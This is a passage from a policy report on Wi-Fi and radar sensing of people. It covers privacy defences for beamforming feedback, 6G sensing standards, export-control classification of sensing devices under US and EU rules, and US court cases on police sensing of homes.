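The guarantee weakens because an eavesdropper sees more than one value. Under the standard rule for combining such guarantees, the ε values of separate releases add up. If a whole report had an ε of 0.1, 40 reports from one walk would have a combined ε of 4, and the limit would rise from 1.11 to about 55. Each report in the Karlsruhe study contained 740 angles, so a guarantee that covered each angle separately would weaken much faster. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker might learn far less. Still, anyone offered a product with a "mathematical privacy guarantee" should ask for ε over a whole walk or a whole day.

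The method fits the existing report format, so current routers could read the results, and it reduced beamforming performance only slightly in simulations. The simulations covered a simple link with two antennas at the router and one at the device, and the simulated eavesdropper tried to estimate how fast someone was moving. Nobody has shown that the method would prevent identification in a real building. One of the researchers works for MediaTek, a chip maker that could try the method.

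A router maker could also offer a setting that stops the router from requesting feedback. Devices send feedback only when the router requests it, so the setting would end all feedback, including from old phones. It would also slow connections, mainly at medium range. Few households would want it on permanently, but a women's refuge or a lawyer's office might.

| Defence | Protection | Cost to the network | Do devices already in use benefit? |
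|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the feedback (802.11bi) | Good against outsiders reading reports, none against the router's operator | Probably small, but some devices must encrypt very quickly | Only if makers can update both the router and the device |
| Scrambling it through the router (Xiao and colleagues) | Outsiders can't interpret the reports, but the router can | A small hardware change in the router | Phones and laptops do, old routers don't |
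| Randomised rounding (Seif and colleagues) | A provable limit for each release, tested only in simulation | Little in simulation | Only devices that receive the new software |
| Adding noise to the signal | Reduces CSI sensing, uncertain for BFI | Slower connections and possible data loss | Perhaps, with extra equipment in the room |
| Asking for feedback less often | Very little | Less up-to-date aiming | Yes, through the router, but to little effect |
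| Not asking for feedback | Removes the reports, leaves direct measurement | Slower connections | Yes, through the router |

For most homes, encryption is the best long-term choice because it adds little overhead and doesn't depend on guessing what future attackers will do. During the transition, however, a single old television that still sends unencrypted feedback may be enough to reveal that someone is moving about. Router makers could prevent this by not requesting feedback from devices that can't encrypt it. The television's connection would be slightly slower, but the owner wouldn't have to replace it.

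None of these defences reliably restricts the person who runs the router. Randomised rounding happens in the phone or laptop, so it also limits what the router learns from the reports, but an operator with suitable equipment could still measure the radio signals directly. An operator could also re-enable requests for feedback. In the Karlsruhe researchers' protest scenario, encryption would stop a stranger outside the café but not a café owner who cooperates with the police. Restricting operators requires limits on products and on use.

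### Sensing in 6G networks

The same choices may soon arise on a larger scale in mobile networks, since engineers plan for 6G to sense its surroundings as well as carry data. No finished 6G standard exists, so none yet requires the consent of people who are sensed or limits who may receive the data. 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile network standards, is still studying the issue. The November 2025 draft of its *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) carries a notice that it has no approval and "shall not be implemented", so an operator's citation of the study does not prove that the operator has privacy safeguards.

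Consent will be harder to handle in mobile networks than in Wi-Fi. An operator can ask its own subscribers, but a mast that senses a street also senses children, customers of other networks and people who left their phones at home. Subscribers can't consent for them by ticking a box in a phone contract. It would make more sense to restrict what the network may infer in public places, for instance to the number of vehicles on a road, and to require a separate justification for inferring anything about individuals.

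To control access, the standard could require the network to check who is requesting sensing data, limit the detail each requester gets and keep a log that a regulator can inspect. These controls are far cheaper to build in before millions of masts are in place. Privacy researchers and regulators who want them should propose them to 3GPP during the study. The Karlsruhe team's experience with 802.11bf suggests that a conference paper alone may come too late.

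### What makers can do without a new standard

Companies that sell motion-sensing products can limit what those products do through an ordinary software update. Four measures would solve most of the problem, provided the companies implement them in a way that someone can check.

Sensing should be off until a user turns it on, and it should stay off after updates and resets. A laboratory can test this fairly easily by checking whether a router sends sensing data to the company while the feature is off. The setting doesn't affect beamforming feedback, which the router may keep requesting for ordinary communication, so makers shouldn't describe the setting as protection against outsiders.

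Notice that sensing is on has to reach people who don't control the account. A message in the app reaches only the person who turned sensing on, who may be the abuser in an abusive relationship. A light on the router would be better, and a notice to each phone that joins the network would be better still, since the router may be in a cupboard. Neither reaches a visitor without a phone, but a sign by the door would, and care homes and holiday lets have no good reason not to put one up.

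Processing the signals inside the device keeps detailed recordings off the company's servers, where staff or hackers might get them or a court might order the company to hand them over. The benefit depends on what the device then uploads. If a router uploads a minute-by-minute log of movement, the log still reveals when the household sleeps. The maker of a burglar alarm could have it upload nothing until the owner sets it.

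A product that only needs to report motion should have no function that names or recognises people. Makers should also block access to the raw measurements through the router's software, because another company could use them to train its own recognition model even if the product displays no names. If a maker later adds identification, it should treat the result as a new product that needs fresh consent. An exception for telling bodies apart within one home would allow useful features, such as ignoring the dog or following one patient.

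Large buyers can get these measures sooner than a standards group can. An internet provider that orders routers by the million, or a hospital group choosing a fall detector, can require all four in the purchase contract, along with a minimum number of years of security updates and, once products support it, encrypted feedback. The contract should also name someone at the manufacturer who receives reports about sensing. Otherwise, a researcher who discovers that a motion sensor can recognise people may end up reporting it to a software security team that finds no bug and closes the case.

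## Applying export controls

A company may offer the same radar or router software to a hospital group in one country and an interior ministry in another. Export controls let a government block the second sale or attach conditions to it, but only if its rules cover the item.

A research group can become an exporter without selling anything. Emailing controlled software or designs abroad usually counts as an export, and under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can also count.

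An exporter normally checks the military list first, then the dual-use list, including its entries for software and technology. If neither list covers the item, the exporter checks whether a catch-all control applies because of the buyer or the expected use. Researchers should also check the exemptions for published information and basic research, which can remove the need for a licence even when the technology is on a list.

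National dual-use lists mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement among exporting states, and many share its entry numbers. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gives the controls in force on 16 December 2025. The EU updated its list on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a summary by a trade-software company, mentions new entries for semiconductors, special materials, information security and aerospace, but none for sensing people. The update also changed some technical thresholds, so EU exporters should check every figure against the new text.

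### Through-wall radar on the US Munitions List

The US Munitions List covers radar that "detects a moving object through a physical obstruction" at a distance of more than 0.2 metres from that obstruction, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A builder's stud finder would normally fall outside this entry because it detects things inside the wall. The Range-R, a through-wall radar that US police use to detect breathing up to 50 feet away, appears to fall well within it.

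The entry applies regardless of a device's power or purpose, so it covers a radar for finding earthquake survivors as well as one for police raids. It could also cover a bedroom fall detector that picks up people walking behind a plasterboard wall. The detector's maker can ask the State Department which list governs the product, and should do so before signing a contract abroad.

The entry covers Wi-Fi sensing only if a router counts as a radar. Read literally, it might, since a sensing router sends out radio waves and detects people from what comes back, and the same category lists radar that "sends and receives communications". But millions of household routers would then be classed as munitions as soon as a software update turned sensing on, which surely nobody intended. A separate item covers passive radar that relies on other people's transmissions, but only below 2 GHz, and ordinary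 Wi-Fi operates above that.

Two other items depend on a system's purpose or funding. One covers electronic systems that are specially designed for intelligence purposes and collect or analyse information from the radio spectrum. A Wi-Fi identification system built for a security service could fall under it, even if the hardware were an ordinary router. The other covers electronic systems being developed with US Defense Department funding, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. A university laboratory with this funding should check the contract's wording before sending a prototype to a partner abroad.

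Most sound and vibration sensors fall outside the Munitions List. It covers gunshot detectors that can locate a shot within two seconds while moving, so microphones fixed to street lamps aren't covered. Unattended ground sensors are covered only if they detect targets automatically, track or recognise them, form their own network and work out their own position. A floor sensor that recognises residents by their footsteps would probably lack at least the ability to work out its own position.

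Many entries on the British military list cover only items specially designed for military use, and a care-home radar would rarely qualify. British and EU exporters of passive sensing products are therefore more likely to find them on a dual-use list than on a military one, if they are listed at all.

### A laser microphone

A laser microphone recovers sound by measuring how a surface vibrates. The dual-use list covers it in entry 6A005.g, but only if the device meets all five of these tests:

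1. Its laser has a continuous output of at least 20 milliwatts.
2. The laser's frequency is stable to 10 MHz or better.
3. The wavelength is between 1,000 and 2,000 nanometres.
4. The optical system can resolve less than 1 nanometre.
5. The optical signal-to-noise ratio is at least 10³, or 1,000.

Some web copies of the list print the threshold in the last test as "103" instead of 10³. An exporter relying on such a copy would wrongly conclude that a device with a ratio of 200 met the test.

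A device that has an output of 30 milliwatts and meets the other four tests is on the list, and exporting it needs a licence. This entry does not cover the same device with an output of 15 milliwatts. If the maker could raise the output above 20 milliwatts with a software update, the exporter should ask the licensing authority how to classify the device before relying on the lower figure.

The entry is a poor guide to how much a device threatens people's privacy. A 15-milliwatt device might still recover a conversation. So might a high-speed camera filming a nearby object, but the list uses quite different criteria for cameras, such as shutter speed and frame rate. None of these criteria measures whether anyone could understand the recovered speech.

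### A 60 GHz room sensor

The second example is a bedroom ceiling radar that operates at around 60 GHz, has an average output of 10 milliwatts and can find a person's direction to within 5 degrees. The first test in the radar entry, 6A008.a, applies to radars operating between 40 and 230 GHz. A radar meets it if its average output exceeds 100 milliwatts, or if it locates objects to within 1 metre in distance and 0.2 degrees in direction. The bedroom radar meets neither condition, even if it measures distance to the centimetre.

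An exporter who stopped there could easily get the classification wrong, because meeting any one of the entry's other tests is enough.

| Test in 6A008 | Does the room sensor meet it? |
|---|---|
| a. Power or accuracy between 40 and 230 GHz | No |
| b. Can tune across more than ±6.25% of its centre frequency | Depends on the band: 57 to 64 GHz is ±5.8%, but 57 to 66 GHz is ±7.3% |
| c. Uses more than two carrier frequencies at once | Depends on the design |
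| d. Has a synthetic-aperture or similar imaging mode | Depends on the design |
| e. Has an electronically scanned antenna | Yes, if it steers its beam electronically, at any power |
| f. Can find the height of non-cooperative targets | Arguably, if it measures how far a person is above the floor |
| g. Is specially designed for use in the air and detects moving targets by Doppler processing | No |
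| h. Uses spread-spectrum or frequency-agility techniques | Depends on the signal |
| i. Has a ground-based range of more than 185 km | No |
| j. Is a laser radar of certain kinds | No |
| k. Uses pulse compression with a ratio above 150 or a compressed pulse shorter than 200 nanoseconds | Almost certainly, if it uses pulse compression at all |
| l. Predicts targets' positions between antenna sweeps, or combines data from certain distant radars | Probably not |

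Test f was presumably written for aircraft, but it sets no minimum height. A resident who carries no device does not cooperate with the radar in the technical sense, and a fall detector may well measure whether that resident is standing or on the floor. A licensing authority might reasonably decide that the test doesn't apply, but the manufacturer should get that decision in writing.

Test k is broad for a different reason. A radar with a compressed pulse of 200 nanoseconds can separate two objects only if their distances from it differ by at least about 30 metres. Any radar that uses pulse compression to follow someone around a bedroom needs a far shorter compressed pulse, so it will meet the test.

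The entry excludes civil automotive radar, and this exclusion should cover most sensors that detect children left in cars. It has no exclusion for medical or care equipment, although the same list excludes medical equipment from some of its camera controls. A hospital supplier can therefore need a licence for a radar that poses little military risk. Test g, by contrast, can leave radar used by the police uncontrolled. The drone-mounted through-wall radar that MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working towards would probably meet the test, but a handheld one would be controlled only if it met a different test.

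An exporter may still be able to sell a product that matches an entry on the control list, sometimes without applying for an individual licence. General authorisations allow many listed items to go to approved destinations on standard conditions. In 2024 general authorisations, EU-wide and national, accounted for 112,794 of the EU's 133,470 dual-use authorisations and notifications, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A German company selling a listed fall detector to British care homes might be able to use one.

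### Software that makes a router detect people

A company that adds motion detection to routers already in people's homes might export only software. Software has no output power, wavelength or antenna to compare with a threshold. The software entries in the radar category, 6D001 and 6D002, apply to software specially designed for developing, producing or using listed equipment, and an ordinary router is not a listed radar.

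Entry 5A001.g, in the telecommunications category, comes closer. It covers equipment specially designed to detect and track moving objects by how they reflect ambient radio signals from non-radar transmitters. Entry 5D001.c covers software specially designed to provide the same functions. Neither entry has a numerical threshold. The note to 5A001.g gives commercial radio, television and mobile-phone base stations as examples of such transmitters. It doesn't mention Wi-Fi, but the examples aren't exhaustive.

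One could reasonably argue that Wi-Fi sensing software fits the entry. A router is a transmitter but not a radar, people are moving objects, and the software measures how they alter the router's signal. A manufacturer could answer that a household's own router is part of the sensing system, so its signal isn't simply "ambient". It could add that a motion alert detects people but doesn't track them, and the entry requires both.

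The manufacturer has the better argument when the product is a simple motion alert. But software that tracks people through a building using a stranger's Wi-Fi matches the entry much more closely, and its exporter should ask for an official classification. The entry excludes systems that need a radio transmission from the target, which would help a company that tracks phones but not one that tracks people who carry no device.

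The list has a more obvious gap for equipment that collects beamforming feedback (BFI). Entry 5A001.f covers equipment that intercepts mobile communications, including metadata sent over the air, but it excludes equipment specially designed to intercept Wi-Fi. The entry therefore doesn't cover a receiver built only to collect neighbours' unencrypted BFI.

Police software can fall under another entry, 5D001.e, which covers software that searches communications or metadata obtained from a service provider through an official interface and maps a person's contacts or tracks their location. If an internet provider gave police a household's motion history, software for analysing it might qualify, but only if the history counted as communications content or metadata, and a log of movement in a hallway arguably doesn't.

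Software can also be controlled because of the equipment it runs. If a room sensor meets one of the radar tests, software specially designed to operate it may need a licence too. Controls on technology, meaning the information needed to develop or make something, are narrower. They generally apply to the part of that information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. For a sensor listed because it steers its beam, that would include the design of the steering system but probably not a method for labelling recordings of falls.

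### Microphones, floors and fibre

The dual-use list covers little of the technology for sensing people through sound and vibration on land. In the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 6—Sensors and "Lasers"*, which follows the same numbering, the acoustic entry covers sonar, underwater microphones and other marine equipment. Its control on underwater vibration sensors expressly excludes geophones, which measure ground movement. The entry therefore doesn't cover a phone microphone used to pick up typing or a geophone used to recognise footsteps.

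Fibre-optic sensing is a partial exception. Entry 6A002.d.3 covers optical fibres specially made or coated to be sensitive to sound, among other things. Border-surveillance equipment could need a licence if it uses such fibre. A system that detects footsteps through ordinary telecommunications fibre would not need one under this entry, even if it detected them just as well.

### Devices for secretly intercepting communications

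The United States also controls exports based on what a device is mainly useful for. *Communications intercepting devices; software and technology for communications intercepting devices*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies to devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting wire, oral or electronic communications. The main entry is 5A980, and related entries cover software and technology. The rule is separate from domestic wiretap law.

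The rule covers a device whose design makes it mainly useful for secret listening, even if it also has innocent uses. Examples include a microphone disguised as a wristwatch and a "spike mike", which picks up speech through a wall. The rule excludes the parabolic microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. A device isn't covered merely because it is small or because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping.

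This test has no minimum power, so it could cover the 15-milliwatt laser microphone that fell outside the dual-use entry. It could also cover a radio system built to recover conversations from the vibrations of objects in a room, since that system would do much the same job as a spike mike. But a general-purpose radar wouldn't count as an interception device just because researchers had once recovered a few words with it.

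Breathing may reveal that someone is asleep, and footsteps may reveal who is walking, but neither is a communication because neither carries a message to anyone. A hidden radar that recorded a person's breathing all night could therefore be more intrusive than many listening devices and still fall outside 5A980. Typing is harder to classify, because a password is not yet a communication while someone is typing it.

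The rule might cover receivers that collect Wi-Fi feedback, for a reason unrelated to the human body. Each BFI report is a message between devices, so a receiver built mainly to collect other people's reports in secret arguably intercepts electronic communications. The argument is weaker for a device that only measures how the radio wave changed, because it reads no message. The rule mentions neither kind of device, so a US exporter of a receiver that collects BFI reports should ask BIS.

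An exporter needs a licence to send a covered device to any destination, including close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS generally approves applications from communications providers and from US federal, state and local government bodies, or people working for them, in the normal course of their work. It generally refuses others, such as an application from a private company that wants to sell a covered device to a foreign police force.

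### The EU's catch-all for surveillance

A product that matches no list entry may still need a licence for export from the European Union. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, applies to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter who is aware of such an intended use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

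Northern Ireland applies this regulation, while Great Britain kept a version that predates Article 5. A company in Belfast may therefore have to notify the authorities about a sale that a company in Bristol could make without doing so, unless another British control applies.

The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people "by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems". The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission published that October, explain each part of the definition but don't mention Wi-Fi sensing. There are good arguments both for and against including Wi-Fi sensing in the definition.

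Wi-Fi sensing is arguably covered. The guidelines' broad description of a telecommunication system includes systems that convey signals by radio, and a Wi-Fi network is clearly one. Sensing software analyses data that the network produces, which is one of the four activities in the definition, and any one of them is enough. The surveillance can also be covert, which under the guidelines means that people can't objectively expect it. Few café customers, for example, expect a router to recognise their walk. Under the guidelines, a system that combines ordinary equipment with AI can also qualify as a whole.

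The guidelines exclude video cameras that film people in public, because a camera doesn't collect data from an information or telecommunication system. A manufacturer could argue that Wi-Fi sensing should be excluded too, because it also observes bodies directly, using radio waves instead of light. The guidelines do mention Wi-Fi under location tracking, but that passage is about tracking a device rather than a body.

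The answer should depend on where the system gets its data.

| System | Does its data come from a telecommunication system? |
|---|---|
| Software that analyses intercepted BFI reports | Probably, since it reads messages sent between devices |
| Software that analyses a router's own CSI | Arguably, though the router is also acting as a sensor |
| A dedicated room radar | Probably not, for the same reason as a camera |
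| Software that searches stored radar recordings | Possibly, since the guidelines say software that analyses stored video could qualify |

If regulators applied the second reading to everything, a state could buy a system that identified people from intercepted network messages, and Article 5 would not apply simply because the messages described human bodies. That would be an odd result, since the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, expressly mention biometric data taken from such systems. The first reading is therefore more convincing for BFI, and the second for radar. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could draw the line elsewhere.

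Most products would also fall outside the definition because they aren't "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The term means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's development, although the product may have other uses. Software designed to recognise passers-by without their knowledge probably meets this test, but a home motion alert or a fall detector doesn't, even if someone later misuses it.

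The exporter must also be aware of the intended misuse. The guidelines require actual knowledge, so a theoretical possibility isn't enough, but an exporter can't avoid the duty by not asking questions. The guidelines' warning signs include marketing that refers to covert surveillance, reports that others have misused a similar product, and a customer with links to a government known for repression.

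Suppose a European company sells software that recognises people through café Wi-Fi. A foreign interior ministry asks to install it along a route that protesters often use, and human-rights bodies have documented that the ministry detains protesters arbitrarily. The company should notify its national authority and wait for a decision. It would have much less reason to notify the authority if a café chain in the same country asked for an anonymous headcount, though it should check that the ministry isn't behind the order.

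Article 5 may still have little effect in practice. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in October 2024 that authorities and exporters had made limited use of it, probably in part because exporters were unsure how it worked. Businesses had asked for practical examples, but the guidelines didn't include case studies. A one-page case study on Wi-Fi sensing would now be useful and could settle what the definition leaves open.

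Some national rules go further than the common EU ones. Flanders and Wallonia require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspecting a prohibited use, even without knowing of one (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). But these rules cover the uses in Article 4, such as weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes, not the human-rights violations in Article 5.

### Published and basic research

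Researchers can often share even listed technology without a licence. The General Technology Note, which applies to the British and EU dual-use lists, exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. A similar note exempts software in the public domain.

Basic research means work that seeks new knowledge without mainly pursuing a practical aim. A study of how bodies reflect radio waves might qualify, but a project to build a better fall detector probably wouldn't. US dual-use rules exempt research in science and engineering, even applied research, if its results are normally published and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A team can therefore lose the exemption by giving a sponsor the right to block publication. Munitions fall under separate rules, so a through-wall radar project needs to be checked against those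 too.

Information is in the public domain only if people can pass it on freely, which gated release can prevent. The Karlsruhe team gives its Wi-Fi recordings only to applicants who promise not to share them, so they don't qualify. This should rarely matter, since no list entry clearly covers recordings of people walking. But a team that released the design of a listed radar on similar terms could need a licence to send it to an approved applicant abroad, even though anyone could have used the design freely if the team had already published it.

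The team should classify the material before choosing how to share it, and apply for any licence while it is vetting applicants. It should not post sensitive files openly just to avoid the paperwork. Researchers should not assume that the exemptions protect them from a catch-all control, because the exemptions apply to the control list and a catch-all depends on what the recipient intends to do. A researcher who knows that a security agency wants help identifying protesters should ask the export authority before helping, even if the underlying method is already published.

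### Proposals to control more

Governments and researchers have proposed wider controls on surveillance technology, mostly to address spyware and facial recognition. In July 2024 the United States proposed adding facial-recognition tools to its national control list. The proposal was still pending when SIPRI described it that October, and it binds exporters only if the current list contains a final entry. A final entry limited to faces would not cover a system that recognises people by their walk.

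*Export Controls and Spyware*, a later SIPRI study (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), recommends that all states consider new list entries and catch-all controls for further kinds of cyber-surveillance tool. It defines these as tools that intelligence agencies, police, or network operators acting for them use to covertly collect or analyse communications data. That definition might cover a system that reads BFI reports, but it would exclude radar, microphones and floor sensors. A government that wanted to control those would have to go beyond SIPRI's proposal.

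A government wanting to control these tools would probably have to act without the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI expects political divisions among its members to hold up new surveillance controls, including a Swiss proposal on phone-hacking tools. But states can add their own entries to their control lists. Britain's list already includes quantum computers, in an entry that lacks the mark used for Wassenaar items, and Germany and Spain have national controls on systems that store communications data for the police. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one EU country can require licences for items on another's national list. A single member state could therefore list software that covertly identifies people through Wi-Fi and give the others a basis for controlling it.

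The EU can consider this now, because in June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the dual-use regulation, with a public consultation in July. Human Rights Watch wants the evaluation to lead to stricter checks by exporters and full disclosure of surveillance exports. According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, Human Rights Watch's research found that EU countries, including Bulgaria and Poland, had exported interception systems and intrusion software to destinations such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda. These cases show that existing controls still let surveillance technology reach governments with poor human-rights records, although they do not involve passive sensing.

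The Commission's figures also suggest that authorities rarely refuse applications. In 2024 EU countries issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials for cyber-surveillance items, so they refused about 4% of the applications they decided. Of the year's 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. Officials aren't necessarily careless, since companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, but outsiders can't easily check. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* reports Human Rights Watch's complaint that the EU publishes types of technology separately from destinations, so nobody can see which technology went where.

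Supporters of wider controls have a good argument even if authorities refuse few applications. Bromley and Maletta point out that licensing records who sells surveillance tools and to whom. It also lets authorities attach conditions and prosecute companies that evade them. At present, a company could sell a Wi-Fi identification system to a repressive government without any official knowing, unless Article 5 applied and the company notified the authorities.

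The strongest practical objection to export controls is that the parts are cheap and the code may be free. Routers are sold everywhere, and anyone can download RuView's code. Published code would usually be exempt from a new list entry. Controls on software are also hard to enforce, because officials may need digital forensics to prove that a company sent a file. A supplier might also keep its software in its own country and analyse a foreign customer's recordings as an online service. SIPRI wants the EU to examine this business model in the case of spyware.

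But RuView's own test results show that free code would not give a government a working surveillance system. A government that wanted to recognise people across a city would probably need a supplier to install equipment, collect recordings, train models and maintain the system. Authorities have a better chance of controlling that work than of stopping downloads of the code. A new control should therefore cover installation, training and remote analysis as well as the software.

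A broad entry covering all software that detects people by radio would include fall alarms, breathing monitors and systems for finding children in cars, so medical suppliers have reason to worry. Small manufacturers might stop selling in some countries to avoid the paperwork, which would hurt patients there more than any repressive government. The radar tests can already cover a bedroom sensor, although they were written for another purpose.

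A narrower entry would avoid most of this harm. It could cover systems specially designed to identify or follow people without their knowledge, and exclude products that only detect a fall, a vital sign or an occupied room. Some companies would describe an identification system as a safety product to avoid the controls, so the exclusion should depend on what the delivered system can do, including after an update. A hospital system that must tell patients apart would still be a difficult case. The authority could offer a general authorisation for sales to hospitals in approved countries, provided the system recognises only enrolled patients and the supplier reports where it was delivered.

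## Rules on who may use the sensing and where

Export licences can do little to control a method that anyone can read about and equipment that anyone can buy. A common answer is to let knowledge circulate freely and punish people who use it to cause harm. The threat of punishment can deter a landlord or a police force only if a rule covers what they do and somebody is likely to find out. Lawmakers and judges wrote most of the relevant rules for other things, such as heat, phone calls, fingerprints and cameras.

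### Police sensing the inside of a home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If pointing a sensor at a home counts as a search, police normally need a warrant first. Otherwise, the amendment doesn't stop them from doing it to any home for any reason.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In 1992, federal agents in a car across the street scanned Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon with a thermal imager. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, so the agents concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. They used the scan, along with tips and utility bills, to get a warrant, and found the plants.

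The Court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was itself a search. Under its rule, police search a home when they use technology to learn something about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the technology is not in general public use.

The government had argued that the imager detected only heat that had already left the house. The Court answered that in a 1967 case, the sound had also already left the phone booth when agents picked it up with a listening device attached to the outside. By this reasoning, a sensor that only receives signals gets no special treatment. The Court also wanted a rule that would cover more advanced systems, and mentioned a "radar flashlight" being developed to find people behind walls.

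The government also argued that the imager showed only crude patches of warmth. The Court replied that in a home "all details are intimate details", and that even a crude imager might reveal when someone took a bath each night. Police also can't know before a scan whether it will pick up something intimate. A police department therefore could not defend a Wi-Fi sensor by saying it detects only whether someone is there.

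The four dissenting justices thought that heat, like the smell of cooking, enters the public domain once it leaves a building, and that drawing conclusions from it is not a search. The majority answered that the measurement itself was the search, whatever analysis followed. If the dissent had won, police using machine learning to draw conclusions about people from faint radio changes could have argued that they recorded only public radio waves and that the rest was inference.

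*Kyllo* seems to cover through-wall radar, but the first well-known appeal involving one, *United States v. Denson*, did not settle the matter. Officers in Wichita had a warrant to arrest Steven Denson and needed reason to believe he was at home. Their handheld radar detected someone inside. Judge Gorsuch (2014), writing for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that using the radar without a warrant posed "grave Fourth Amendment questions". The court did not answer them because the officers had enough other evidence. Denson held the utility account, seemed to have no job, was hiding from the authorities, and had an electricity meter that one officer described as "going crazy".

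The radar came up again because the officers had searched the house for other people who might attack them. Gorsuch reasoned that if a radar shows nobody else is there, police can't justify such a search by claiming to fear a hidden accomplice. But the court could not say that the radar had ruled out the danger, because nobody had told it how far into the house the device could detect people or whether it could tell one person from several. A defence lawyer in a similar case should ask for the device's test results, including how often it misses a second person.

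Police can't cite *Denson* as permission to use radar without a warrant, because the court upheld the arrest on other grounds. The safer reading of the two cases is that police need a warrant except in an emergency.

### Whether Wi-Fi is too common for the Kyllo rule

The "general public use" condition could be a serious weakness for Wi-Fi. The Court never defined the phrase. The dissent pointed out that the manufacturer had made nearly 1,000 of the imagers, that an earlier model had sold in the thousands, and that anyone could rent one by phone. The majority still treated the technology as uncommon. The dissenters called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment spreads.

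Comcast's motion sensing is available on tens of millions of routers, so a prosecutor could argue that Wi-Fi sensing is now in general public use. There are two good replies. First, the majority wrote "at least where" the technology is uncommon, which leaves open whether using common technology can also be a search. Second, the majority took the condition that the technology be uncommon from an earlier case about aircraft and declined to re-examine it.

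The second reply is that people commonly use Wi-Fi to sense their own homes, but hardly anyone uses it to sense a stranger's home from the street. On that view, officers who collected beamforming feedback (BFI) from a van would be using a rare technique, even though routers are common. This is the better reading, but it would weaken if free software made such spying easy. A legislature could remove the doubt by requiring a warrant for sensing inside homes, however common the equipment becomes.

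### Signals that leave the home

Police could also argue that people give up their privacy by using Wi-Fi, because its signals travel outside. Judge Rawlinson (2019), in *United States v. Norris*, accepted a version of this argument for the Ninth Circuit. FBI agents had traced child sexual abuse material to a flat, but the residents were not responsible. Somebody nearby was using their router without permission. The agents walked around the building using software to measure the signal strength of the unknown device, which led them to the flat next door. CYB3RCRIM3 (2013), a blog on computer crime law, reports that both sides agreed the software only received signals and sent none into the flat.

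The court held that this was not a search. It distinguished *Kyllo* because Alexander Norris had reached beyond his home by connecting to a neighbour's router, whereas Kyllo's activities had stayed indoors. Harvard Law Review's *United States v. Norris* (2019) criticises this distinction because the heat from Kyllo's lamps also left his home, and almost everything people do online sends a signal outside.

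*Norris* is a weak precedent for sensing bodies. Norris chose to connect to someone else's router, whereas people don't choose to disturb radio waves when they breathe. The agents also located only a transmitter and did not learn what anyone in the flat was doing. Prosecutors would have a better argument for beamforming feedback information (BFI), because phones transmit it. But a phone normally sends it to its owner's router, without the owner knowing that it could reveal anyone's movements.

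### Records that companies hold

Police may not need a sensor if an internet provider already has a history of movement in the home. American courts long held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) refused to apply this rule to phone-location records in *Chatrie v. United States*.

Police investigating a bank robbery obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. By six votes to three, the Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours of his movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

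The government argued that Chatrie had shared his location data voluntarily because he had turned the location feature on himself, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority disagreed, partly because Google's requests to turn the feature on did not explain how much data it collected. The same reasoning would help a customer who had turned on motion sensing without understanding what it recorded. The customer could add that the records concern the inside of a home, which *Kyllo* protects most strongly.

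The government's best answer would be that people can easily live without motion alerts. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS Holds That Cell Phone User Has Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* (2026), the Court relied on phones being a "pervasive and insistent part of daily life" and said that using one automatically shares the user's location. Few people would say that about a router's motion log. A visitor who never agreed to anything has a stronger claim not to have shared the data, but may have trouble showing that a record of movement in someone else's home is about them.

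Police requests can grow fast once a company holds useful records. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Companies that offer motion sensing could also store their data on customers' own devices, which would protect customers even before a court decides whether *Chatrie* applies.

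### Radio rules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricts who may use ultra-wideband imaging systems designed to detect people or objects behind a wall. These systems spread a weak signal over a very wide range of frequencies. Only police, fire and rescue services under state or local authority may operate them, and they must tell the FCC where they plan to do so. Federal agencies such as the FBI answer to a different spectrum authority, so this limit does not apply to them.

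The FCC adopted these limits mainly to prevent interference with other radio services, so they do not require a warrant. A useful side effect under *Kyllo* is that they help keep this kind of radar out of general public use.

The limits don't cover ordinary Wi-Fi, because its channels are too narrow. An ultra-wideband signal occupies at least 500 MHz or at least a fifth of its centre frequency, while the widest Wi-Fi 7 channel is 320 MHz, about 5% of the frequency it uses. The FCC restricts the power and frequencies of Wi-Fi equipment, but not who may use it or for what. So a landlord who is barred from aiming an ultra-wideband radar at a tenant's wall is still allowed to run a router next door that picks up some of the same movement.

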